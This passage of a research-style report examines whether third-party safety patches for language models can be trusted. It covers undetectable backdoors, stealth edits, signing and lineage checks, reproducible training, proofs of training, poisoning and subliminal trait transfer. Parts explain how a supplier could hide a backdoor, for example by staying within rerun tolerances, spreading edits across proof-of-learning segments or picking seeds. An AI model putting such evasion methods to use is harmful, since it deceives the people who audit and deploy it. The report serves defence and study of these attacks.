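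Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the lattice version, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do. The backdoor therefore gives the attacker no advantage over them, even though it is hidden.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks in general. The proof requires honest developers to obfuscate their models too, scrambling them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. The version for language models also needs a way of hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the construction as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider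 this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in deep networks, and even a tester with unlimited computing power would gain little advantage in detecting it. But the first layer must again consist of random numbers that training doesn't change, whereas training changes a language model's first layer. A patch supplier also starts from weights that somebody else has published, so it can't choose the base model's random numbers. It chooses those used in its own fine-tuning, such as the starting values of an adapter, but none of these proofs shows that a backdoor could hide there.

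The result closest to the case of a patch is *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in which the backdoor is added to a finished image classifier. Under the paper's assumptions, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean comparison model, even if the tester has the original weights. However, the comparison model is the original with random noise added to some of its weights, rather than the original itself. Eggen and colleagues object that such a model would not occur naturally.

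The guarantee is also weaker than in the signature construction. The tester's advantage goes to zero as the network grows, but the proof does not establish how fast, so it could still be large at the sizes tested. One network, a ResNet-18, classified 86.8% of a standard set of pictures correctly, both as released and with the noise alone, but only 78.3% on average with the backdoor. A simple accuracy test would therefore catch many of the backdoored copies, although three specialised detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the experiments. The accuracy test would be much less useful for the vision transformer, another type of network, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

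Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison model in their own attack on image classifiers, but they only conjecture that the attack is undetectable. They limit this conjecture to cases where the tester has no clean model.

### How unlikely a test is to hit a stealth edit

A different kind of theorem applies directly to language models. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, study small edits that change a model's response to a single chosen prompt. They prove a limit on how often other prompts activate the edit:

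P(a random test prompt activates the edit) ≤ 2^(−(1 + d)/2)

Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal states on the test prompts, which measures how easily a simple cut separates one state from another. It is high when the states are spread out in many directions. If d were 39, the limit would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and 1,000 random prompts would have at most a 0.1% chance of activating the edit. If d were 9, the limit would be one in 32. In the three models that Sutton and colleagues tested, d tended to be low in the early layers, so the guarantee was weaker there.

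An attacker can also choose the trigger at random, for example by adding random typos to a prompt. The same formula, with d measured on the possible triggers, then limits the chance that any particular test prompt activates the edit, however carefully the tester wrote that prompt in advance.

Sutton and colleagues call such edits "undetectable", which is too strong if the adopter has the base model. The theorems limit what someone can find by trying prompts, but they don't cover subtracting the base weights from the patched ones. An edit made inside an existing layer replaces one row of one matrix and one column of another, so subtraction would expose it as readily as a Lazarus edit, unless the supplier had changed other weights too.

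### "Undetectable backdoors exist, so no patch can be trusted"

This argument sounds simple, but it needs four premises:

1. Some backdoors escape every efficient test.
2. A supplier could put one of them into the patch.
3. The adopter has no more information than the tester in the proofs.
4. An adopter who can't detect a backdoor can't protect against it.

If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, some backdoors escape every efficient test. Which models can hide such backdoors depends on whether the tester has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is a broader claim than their white-box theorems support.

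Whether a supplier could put such a backdoor into a patch is much less certain. None of the white-box proofs covers an ordinary fine-tune or adapter for a normal language model. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned training examples also have a limitation. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training fails too.

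Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded as they got more examples when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

This result is of limited help to an adopter, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and someone deciding whether to install a patch normally has none. It also applies to reconstructing the trigger rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. It implies that an attacker who wants an unlearnable trigger rule has to use another method, such as writing the weights directly.

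Nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary patches can be made impossible to find, but they can still be hard to find. Bulut's reading of the weights missed all 48 backdoored adapters.

The premise about information fits patches worst, because the adopter has the base model. But an honest patch changes that model too, so the adopter would also need to know what an honest version of this particular patch looks like. Choudhary and colleagues prove that knowing the original weights gives no advantage in their setting, because the clean comparison model has also changed.

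The supplier's explanation can provide some of the missing information. Undetectability is always judged against what an honest procedure would produce, so a supplier who names the base model, the data and the training method also indicates what an honest result should look like. If the supplier described only ordinary fine-tuning, random noise in the weights or obfuscated weights would need an explanation.

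A supplier might offer a plausible reason for obfuscating a patched model. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that honest companies would do so to protect trade secrets and private training data. An adopter who accepts this reason gives up much of the benefit of having the weights, because the proof that a backdoor can be undetectable applies to obfuscated weights. It seems wiser to refuse patches made with steps that make inspection harder and do nothing for safety. The supplier could still misstate how it made the patch, so adopters have reason to want evidence of the procedure it used.

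### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The last premise, that protection requires detection, is false in at least some cases. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare protecting against a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands. Soap removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them, and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo some large number, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u and asks for

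P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

Suppose the question is 7 + 5, with arithmetic modulo 100 and u = 61. Adding u to 7 and subtracting it from 5 gives 68 and 44. The program adds these and gets 12, the correct answer, because the u cancels out. It never receives the original question, so a wrong answer planted for 7 + 5 does no damage.

Each attempt calls the program three times, and all three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common result, without finding out which questions the program gets wrong. After 101 attempts, the correct result has a majority about 99% of the time.

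The method relies on a special property of addition, which is that anyone can break a sum into random sums and reassemble the answer. For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The model must also be accurate on average. They assume nothing about how an attacker built the model, and the defence only has to query it. But they also prove that no such defence can work for every kind of data, so any defence of this kind must assume something about the true answers.

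Nobody seems to have such a result for the tasks people give a language model. No one knows how to split a request for a web server into random requests and combine the answers into the right program. The adopter could have another model rephrase every prompt, which would probably destroy a trigger made of random symbols but probably leave one such as "the year is 2028" intact, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that their approach could one day work on real models.

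Whether simpler remedies work also depends on the attack. The 2022 paper proposes adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean pictures cut one backdoor's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9%, but two others still worked at least 99% of the time.

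A defender could also try to catch the trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the defender sees each input and has to recognise the trigger. An efficient defence exists for decision trees of reasonable size, but they prove that none exists for efficient programs in general, assuming that strong obfuscation is possible. Ordinary language models lie somewhere between these cases, and the theorem doesn't show where.

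### What no amount of testing can certify

The signature construction rules out a general test that certifies a model as free of backdoors by running it on prompts. If a test passes 99% of models without backdoors, an attacker can make backdoored versions that pass at practically the same rate. This holds for any feasible number of prompts, however cleverly they are chosen.

The formal theorem is about classifiers, but a language model's prompt can easily hold a signature, and Draguns and colleagues' work suggests that the model's weights can implement a signature check. A company that tests models only by running them therefore can't certify that they have no backdoor. It would also need evidence from the weights or from how the supplier made the patch.

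## What signatures and lineage records prove

A supplier can back up its account of a patch with records included with the file. These records bear on four separate questions, though people often treat them as a single kind of proof. Integrity is whether the file has changed since somebody recorded its contents. Origin is who signed it. Lineage is which base model and which steps produced it. Safety is how the patched model behaves, including on untested inputs. Current schemes handle integrity and origin well and lineage rather poorly, and none measures safety.

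### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash, the fingerprint that a company records when it pins a version, changes if anyone alters a single weight. Suppose the company with the coding assistant downloads its malware-refusing patch from a mirror site. If it gets the hash from the supplier's own site, it can tell whether the mirror's copy differs from the supplier's. A hash posted next to the file on the mirror proves much less, because whoever replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

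A digital signature solves that problem. The supplier signs the hash with its secret key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can still alter the file but can't sign the altered version.

If the impostor in the earlier example copies the signature file along with the genuine patch, the signature is correctly accepted as valid, because the company is getting the supplier's model. The signature becomes useful if the impostor tampers with the next update, because the impostor can't produce a valid supplier signature for the altered version.

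A signature check works only if the company knows whose signature to expect. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check for a specific IBM identity when they verify a Granite model. Without that step, a valid signature shows only that somebody signed the file. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their edited model under the misspelled name "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid.

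The other three claims on the patch's label, about its base and its changes, can all be false under a valid signature.

### Who signs models

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The signing program lists every file in the release, including the configuration and the tokenizer, with its hash and signs the whole list once, so swapping any file invalidates the signature.

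The publisher can sign with a company certificate or with a key it made itself. It can also use Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate tied to an online account and records the signing in a public log.

Several large developers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In its example, the page for Meta's Llama 3.1, the badge shows that NVIDIA published this copy but doesn't show that Meta made or checked it. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced the same for its Command models.

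Google's model hub Kaggle has prototyped a more ambitious system, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The hub automatically signs each model with the uploader's identity, checks the signature and displays the result. Someone who took over Meta's account would also get a valid signature, so OpenSSF slightly overstates the benefit when it promises "no more guessing" about whether a model came from Meta or a fake account.

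Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models for 2026. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered Hugging Face, but it predates OMS. Most known signers are large companies signing their own releases, which doesn't help much with a safety patch from a small outside supplier.

The fake Privacy Filter shows that users rely on a model's description and popularity instead. Its description was copied word for word from OpenAI's, and it had more than 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to the security blog Hive Security. A signature would have exposed the fake only if OpenAI had signed the real model and users had looked for OpenAI's name. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs show a model's provenance and audit status before anyone can download it. They also warn that popularity is not evidence of safety.

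### Declared lineage

A patched file has a different hash from its base, so hashes alone can't show that one came from the other. The usual evidence of that link is the supplier's statement. Hugging Face has a metadata field for the base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA*. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1.92 million models on the site, 29.6% had a base model listed and 7.1% had a training dataset listed.

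An AI bill of materials puts such statements in machine-readable form. It covers the model, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using whatever information the repositories contained. The bills scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 39% named a dataset, and only 211 described the model meaningfully.

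These figures measure how much information is available, not how many suppliers publish a bill of materials. A filled-in field also raises the score even if its contents are false, so a dishonest supplier could score very well. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to an internet standards body that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record lineage without cryptographic verification.

C2PA, a standard for revealing tampering with photos and video, adds a signature to the record. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a fine-tuned model as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each of which can have its own hash. An adapter has the same two ingredients. If the coding assistant's supplier followed this guidance, the company could compare the listed base hash with that of the official release. But the supplier writes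 the list, so a supplier who used a stranger's fine-tune could still list the official model. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that trust in the list depends on the signer's identity.

C2PA also doesn't specify how to embed a record in GGUF files, though it does for Safetensors files, according to the documentation of *c2pa-ml 0.2.0*, a software library that adds its own method for GGUF. Since volunteers make many of the GGUF files, the record is likely to be lost when a file passes from one party to another.

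The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, distinguishes three levels of model signing. The most basic lets users check that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, the next links a model to what it came from, and the most advanced adds structured statements that software can check against a company's policy. The signatures from NVIDIA, IBM and Cohere appear to be at the basic level.

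### Testing lineage

An adopter can check whether a model was built from its declared base, because fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the ones they started from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model's roughly 15 gigabytes and compares those weights with the weights at the same positions in 37 well-known base models. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

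One test of a lineage-checking tool used 15 public models whose publishers had documented the parent model. Comparing each model with eight candidate bases gave 120 pairs, of which 13 were true matches and 107 were not. The tool found all 13 and wrongly flagged none of the 107. With so few true matches, the true positive rate could still be as low as about 79%. If the 107 pairs were independent, the false positive rate would be at most about 3%, but they reuse the same few models, so the test can't rule out a higher rate.

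A similarity score between two models needs to be compared with scores for unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between one measure of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir say that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores for unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

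A supplier can also disguise a model's origin, for example by reordering the neurons in a layer, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but upsets an entry-by-entry comparison. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this by multiplying the matrices that carry information into and out of each block. The product M stays the same when the neurons change places. Part of M looks alike in all trained models of this type, so they remove it:

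R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its number of rows and I is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' remainders R. It perfectly separated related from unrelated models in two small benchmarks, and it correctly identified three of ten public models as relatives of Llama-2 and the other seven as unrelated to it.

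Thakur and Khoury call a model related if it scores higher than every unrelated model in a comparison set. With n independent models in that set, the method can only guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1/(n + 1). With seven models, that limit is one in eight, however large the gap in scores.

Neither tool would catch the lineage problem in the coding assistant. A patch built on a stranger's fine-tune of the official model still descends from the official model, so it would pass. Thakur and Khoury's score shows shared ancestry, but not which model came from which or what came in between. A high score is also little evidence against small edits, since a change such as a Lazarus edit of seven neurons would barely affect the similarity of the whole model.

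If the company suspects a particular public fine-tune, it can test for it with a method that Bin Adil and Aamir developed for merged models. Let y be the patched weights, x₀ the official base and x₁ the suspected fine-tune. The company finds the number β that best fits

y − x₀ ≈ β(x₁ − x₀)

Changes from separate training runs point in nearly unrelated directions, so β should be near 1 if the supplier built the patch on the fine-tune and near 0 if the supplier never used it. On one merged model with a published recipe, the method recovered the proportions to within 0.011. It can only identify parent models that are included in the comparison.

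With an adapter, the company supplies its own copy of the base model and can check that copy's hash. The adapter could still contain changes taken from someone else's model, but they would all be in the small file under review.

Lineage tests can also use outputs alone, which helps when the adopter can reach a model only through an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends two models the same random prompts, counts how often their next tokens agree, and checks whether the agreement is significantly higher than with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. A supplier's true claim would therefore fail the test 10% to 20% of the time. The paper does not evaluate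 the test against suppliers who try to evade it. An adopter who has the weights would do better to compare those.

### Statements signed by hardware

All the records so far depend on the supplier's account or on traces in the finished weights. Hardware attestation adds a witness to the training run. Some processors contain a secret key from their manufacturer and can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't alter. The processor hashes what goes in and what comes out, and signs a statement of roughly this form:

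sign(hash(base), hash(data), hash(program), hash(patched weights))

The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. If the supplier had started from a stranger's fine-tune, the base hash in the statement would not match the official release, so the company would detect the substitution even if it had never heard of the stranger's model.

Erfan and colleagues list several such systems. AICert ties a training configuration and dataset hashes to the resulting model, Atlas combines protected hardware with public logs, and Laminator produces hardware-backed statements about a model's properties. C2PA's guidance also lets publishers attach an attestation. There seem to be no adoption figures for any of them.

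With attestation, the adopter relies on the chip, its manufacturer and the program that ran instead of the supplier's word. Attestation doesn't show that the training data or program is good. If the dataset contains 250 poisoned examples, the processor will sign a correct hash of it, and the finished model may have a backdoor. Someone still has to read the data and the program, which a supplier may want to keep private. If both are available, the adopter can also consider repeating the training.

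### "Signed by a known publisher, therefore safe"

A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key signed the file. To conclude that the file is safe, a user must also assume that the publisher is honest, competent and uncompromised.

A well-known name is some evidence of honesty, since a large company has more to lose from getting caught than an anonymous account does. It is weaker evidence of competence. An honest publisher can fine-tune a base model that already contains a backdoor, or use data that someone else has poisoned, and sign the result in good faith. A signature also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, and would not have kept RealSafe-R1 from refusing so many harmless prompts.

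The assumption that nobody has compromised the publisher has failed before. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted malware into a software update before the company signed it. HiddenLayer points out that customers' systems accepted the update because its signature was valid. Google (2025), which helped develop model signing, says its assurance depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. Zeng and colleagues warn that an insider with write access could edit a model's weights before release, and the publisher would then sign the edited file.

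Signatures are worth having even though they were never meant to establish safety. A publisher who has signed a backdoored patch can't easily deny having released it, and investigators can look for other files signed with the same key. Signing also makes it harder to replace a file unnoticed. The account Mir2k uploaded clean templates and swapped in malicious ones days later. An OMS signature on the original files would not have matched the replacements.

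Mir2k could have signed the new files. With Sigstore, that would have left a second entry in the public log that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, but the entry only matters if somebody checks the log. A publisher who signs with its own key need not leave a public entry at all. It is also hard to hold an account accountable when there is no real name behind it. A company that sells safety patches under its own name is much easier to hold accountable, because a customer who kept the signed file can show exactly what the company released.

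## Reproducing a patch from its recipe

Besides signing its patch, a supplier can publish the recipe (the base model, data, code and settings) so that others can repeat the training and check that they get the same patch. Software developers have a similar practice called reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the program that the developer distributes. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) calls for the same in AI, but points out that publishing the whole recipe is not enough, because someone who follows it faithfully can still get different weights.

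### How close the match has to be

The strictest standard is that the reproduced patch is identical to the published one bit for bit, so the two files have the same hash. A match rules out any editing after training, so a saboteur would have to put the backdoor into the recipe, where other people can look for it.

Even then, the supplier can choose the random seed, which sometimes determined whether refusals weakened in Cao and colleagues' runs. A supplier could try many seeds and publish the one with the weakest refusals, and the recipe would still reproduce the patch exactly. Repeating the run with a few other seeds would probably expose this.

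A looser standard accepts the patch if its weights are close to those of the rerun:

‖W(published) − W(rerun)‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ has to be large enough to allow for differences between honest reruns, so a saboteur can hide changes within it. Suppose an honest rerun of an 8-billion-parameter model is off by 0.00001 in every weight, which gives a total distance of about 0.9. A saboteur who changed only seven neurons, or about 86,000 weights, could move each weight by 0.003, 300 times as much, and stay within the same distance. A checker should therefore also look at the largest difference in each neuron.

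The loosest standard requires only that the two models behave alike in tests. It can expose a supplier whose advertised refusal rate nobody else can reproduce. But it rules out almost no backdoors, because the test prompts don't contain the trigger. Comparing training statistics is not much better. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues note in *OpGuard* that engineers often compare the loss (the model's average prediction error) of two runs to find a fault, but that the loss is noisy and shows little about why the runs diverged.

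### Why two identical runs differ

The main cause is rounding, which is also why different chips produce different results. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and combines the partial sums.

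Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always returns the same bits, so parallel hardware alone does not make the result random. The result can change when numbers are added in a different order. Some fast attention programs add partial results in whatever order the parallel units finish. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes its outputs.

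Training also uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the examples and to set an adapter's starting values. Reusing the same seed reproduces these numbers on one machine. But *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same seed produces different numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

Small differences can grow, because every training step starts from the result of the previous one. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), runs with the same seed and settings differed by up to about 0.02 nats. If that is the gap in loss, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token differed by about 2%. Rounding could even determine whether some of the less stable runs stalled.

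### What exact repetition costs

Repeating a run exactly is easiest on the same kind of machine. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes a deterministic mode for its training software. This mode generally also requires the same number of GPUs and the same software versions, and it doesn't always work. For DeepSeek-V4, two parts of the program still gave different results from run to run with the official switches on, and the settings that fixed this worked only for short texts.

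The mode also makes training slower. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention can lower training throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a schedule that speeds up the affected step by up to 1.28 times. For inference, Hatta gives an initial throughput loss of about 61.5%, which later software reduced to about 34%.

Other work has removed some of the conditions. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that delivers identical batches of training data regardless of the number of GPUs. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating a whole reinforcement-learning run bit for bit, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the example.

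Getting the same bits on different kinds of hardware is harder. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote a library, RepOps, that forces every machine to add in the same order, round the same way and draw the same random numbers. They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. On their full cluster, training ran about five times slower than with ordinary software. To limit the slowdown, they trained at 8-bit precision, which left the model somewhat worse at predicting text than a 16-bit version.

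### Repeating the coding assistant's patch

No one seems to have published figures for repeating an 8-billion-parameter adapter run, but Donaghy and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate. If the supplier trained the coding assistant's adapter with three passes over 15,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the run would have processed 45 million tokens. RealSafe-R1 used the same number of examples.

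Adapter training takes roughly four arithmetic operations per base weight and token: two to compute the output and two to carry the error back through the model. Full fine-tuning takes about six, because it also computes an update for every base weight. The adapter run therefore needs about

4 × 8 billion × 45 million = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations

Donaghy and colleagues achieved about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, using ordinary software on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At that speed, a single H100 would train the adapter in about an hour. Fine-tuning is often less efficient than their run, so four hours is a more cautious estimate. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the rerun would cost between $3 and $12.

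An exact match across different hardware would cost more. At 16-bit precision on eight GPUs, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than ordinary software. That slowdown would raise the estimate to between 12 and 48 hours, or about $36 to $145, assuming the library worked equally well for adapters. Even the higher figure is small for a company that plans to run the model on its own servers.

Repeating the base model's training is much harder. Training Open-1B, which is much smaller than the coding assistant, took almost 28 days on 48 H100s. That is about 32,000 GPU-hours, or $96,000 at the same price. Many developers also keep their training data private. People who rerun a patch therefore usually have to trust the base model, which could contain a backdoor.

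### Checking without a full rerun

A checker can save work by repeating only parts of the training. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the supplier saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) at intervals and records the data used between them. The checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and accepts that segment if the resulting weights are close enough to the supplier's.

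A dishonest supplier can falsify one segment of the training record and hope that nobody checks it. If the coding assistant's adapter learned from 16 examples per step, its training had about 2,800 steps, or 28 segments of 100 steps. A checker who repeats seven of the 28 has a 75% chance of missing a single false one. A supplier can also spread a change over many segments, keeping each part small enough to fall within the tolerance. Or it could start from weights it already has and invent a record that appears to lead to them. Donaghy and colleagues warn that proof-of-learning could miss a backdoor, since planting one takes so few examples.

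Their own method removes the tolerance. For Open-1B they published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, so anyone with suitable consumer hardware can repeat a step and compare the bits. They hope that many volunteers will together cover the whole run. Full coverage matters because 1,000 random checks would have only about a 1.2% chance of catching a single false step among the 80,957. The volunteers also depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary, so a fault in the library could affect both the original run and the check.

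For an adapter that takes an hour to train, spot checks save very little. The company might as well repeat the whole run.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

Rerunning the recipe requires the supplier to reveal its data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. The supplier first makes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the data and weights, so that it can't change them later.

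Proofs of training used to work only for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including Kaizen and ZKAudit. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended them to language models by proving only the training of an adapter.

| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Commitment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | Included |
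| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 218 s |
| zkLoRA | One adapter step, with one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s | 156–554 s |
| zkLLMPoT | A test score, with no training | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 138–206 s |

In Liao and colleagues' work, the commitments for a one-example step on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 232 seconds, and the proof took between 122 and 249 seconds. The coding assistant's patch would need 45,000 such steps. If each step took that long, one NVIDIA A100 GPU would need six to eight months to produce the full proof, though the supplier could divide the work among many GPUs.

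Checking a proof took 2.23 seconds per step for the same model, which adds up to 28 hours. Unless the supplier found a way to combine the proofs, checking them would take the company far longer than repeating the training. So the method is worthwhile only if the data must stay secret, and in that case the company can't inspect the data for poisoned examples.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, though their comparison leaves out zkLoRA. In their method, the supplier instead proves how well the model scores on a test. The supplier commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the supplier cannot tailor the model to them. The supplier then proves the committed model's score. The reported times are sums of separate measurements on artificial numbers, not the time of a complete proof.

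The system's name refers to "proof of training", which is misleading because the proof doesn't cover how the supplier obtained the weights. The proof is useful when a model's weights are secret, but anyone who adopts an open-weight patch can run the same test directly.

### A poisoned recipe reproduces perfectly

Suppose a few hundred of the supplier's 15,000 examples pair a malware request containing a secret phrase with an answer that complies. The company repeats the recipe and gets a file with the same hash. The match confirms that the recipe produces the supplier's patch, but by following it the company has trained the same backdoor into its own copy.

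Reproducing the patch therefore lets the company check the data and code, which people can read, instead of the weights. One person could read 15,000 examples in 125 hours, at 30 seconds each. Every malware request in this dataset should end in a refusal, so the company can narrow the work by having another model list the ones that don't. A reader can recognize such an exception in the data because the answer contradicts the patch's stated purpose, but it would be very hard to see in the weights.

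Other problems are harder to spot. A reader may miss a subtle security hole in a sample program. They may also overlook missing examples, such as the absence of any Hausa, unless they think to check. The company also has to review the training code, which could add or change examples while it runs.

Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but they claim it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim is too strong, because the auditor can be certain which data the model learned from, but not what it learned from that data.

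### Traits that no reader can see in the data

Subliminal learning shows how large the gap can be. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal.

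The student often picked up the preference, even though a reader could not have found it by studying the training numbers. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, and it was strongest at middle adapter ranks. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With a prompt that named ChatGPT in both training and testing, up to 97.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. That share fell to 0.9% when they tested the same student with Qwen's default prompt.

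That is less reassuring for an adopter than it sounds, because many safety patches are adapters whose rank the supplier chooses. The prompt also acts just like a trigger, so a company that tests the model with one system prompt could miss a trait that appears with another.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a love of wolves. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) used GPT-2, a small older model, and trained a teacher to agree with users' false statements. After training on 250 of the teacher's number lists, the student agreed with about 94% of such statements, up more than 50 percentage points. A simple text-similarity program scored the answers, so the exact figure is uncertain.

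Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only paraphrased existing texts, and strict filters checked that the meaning stayed the same. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

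The original effect seems to require that the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell almost to zero when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the numbers reflect small peculiarities in the teacher's weights, which a student picks up as it learns to copy the numbers only if it started from the same weights. Sharing a base model isn't always enough, since Nief and colleagues did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

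Draganov and colleagues found a related form of poisoning that crosses between models, so an adopter can't assume that data from an unrelated model is safe. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on short, ordinary-looking answers written by Google's Gemma-3, a planted preference for Ronald Reagan appeared in 74% of its test answers, compared with 0% after training on clean data. The poisoning survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model rewrote every answer. It could also be made to depend on a password.

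These results have limits. Every example in the main tests came from a teacher with the preference, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data. Mixing in examples from other sources should therefore help, which it would not do against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Making a model like a politician is also very different from disabling its refusals. Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data.

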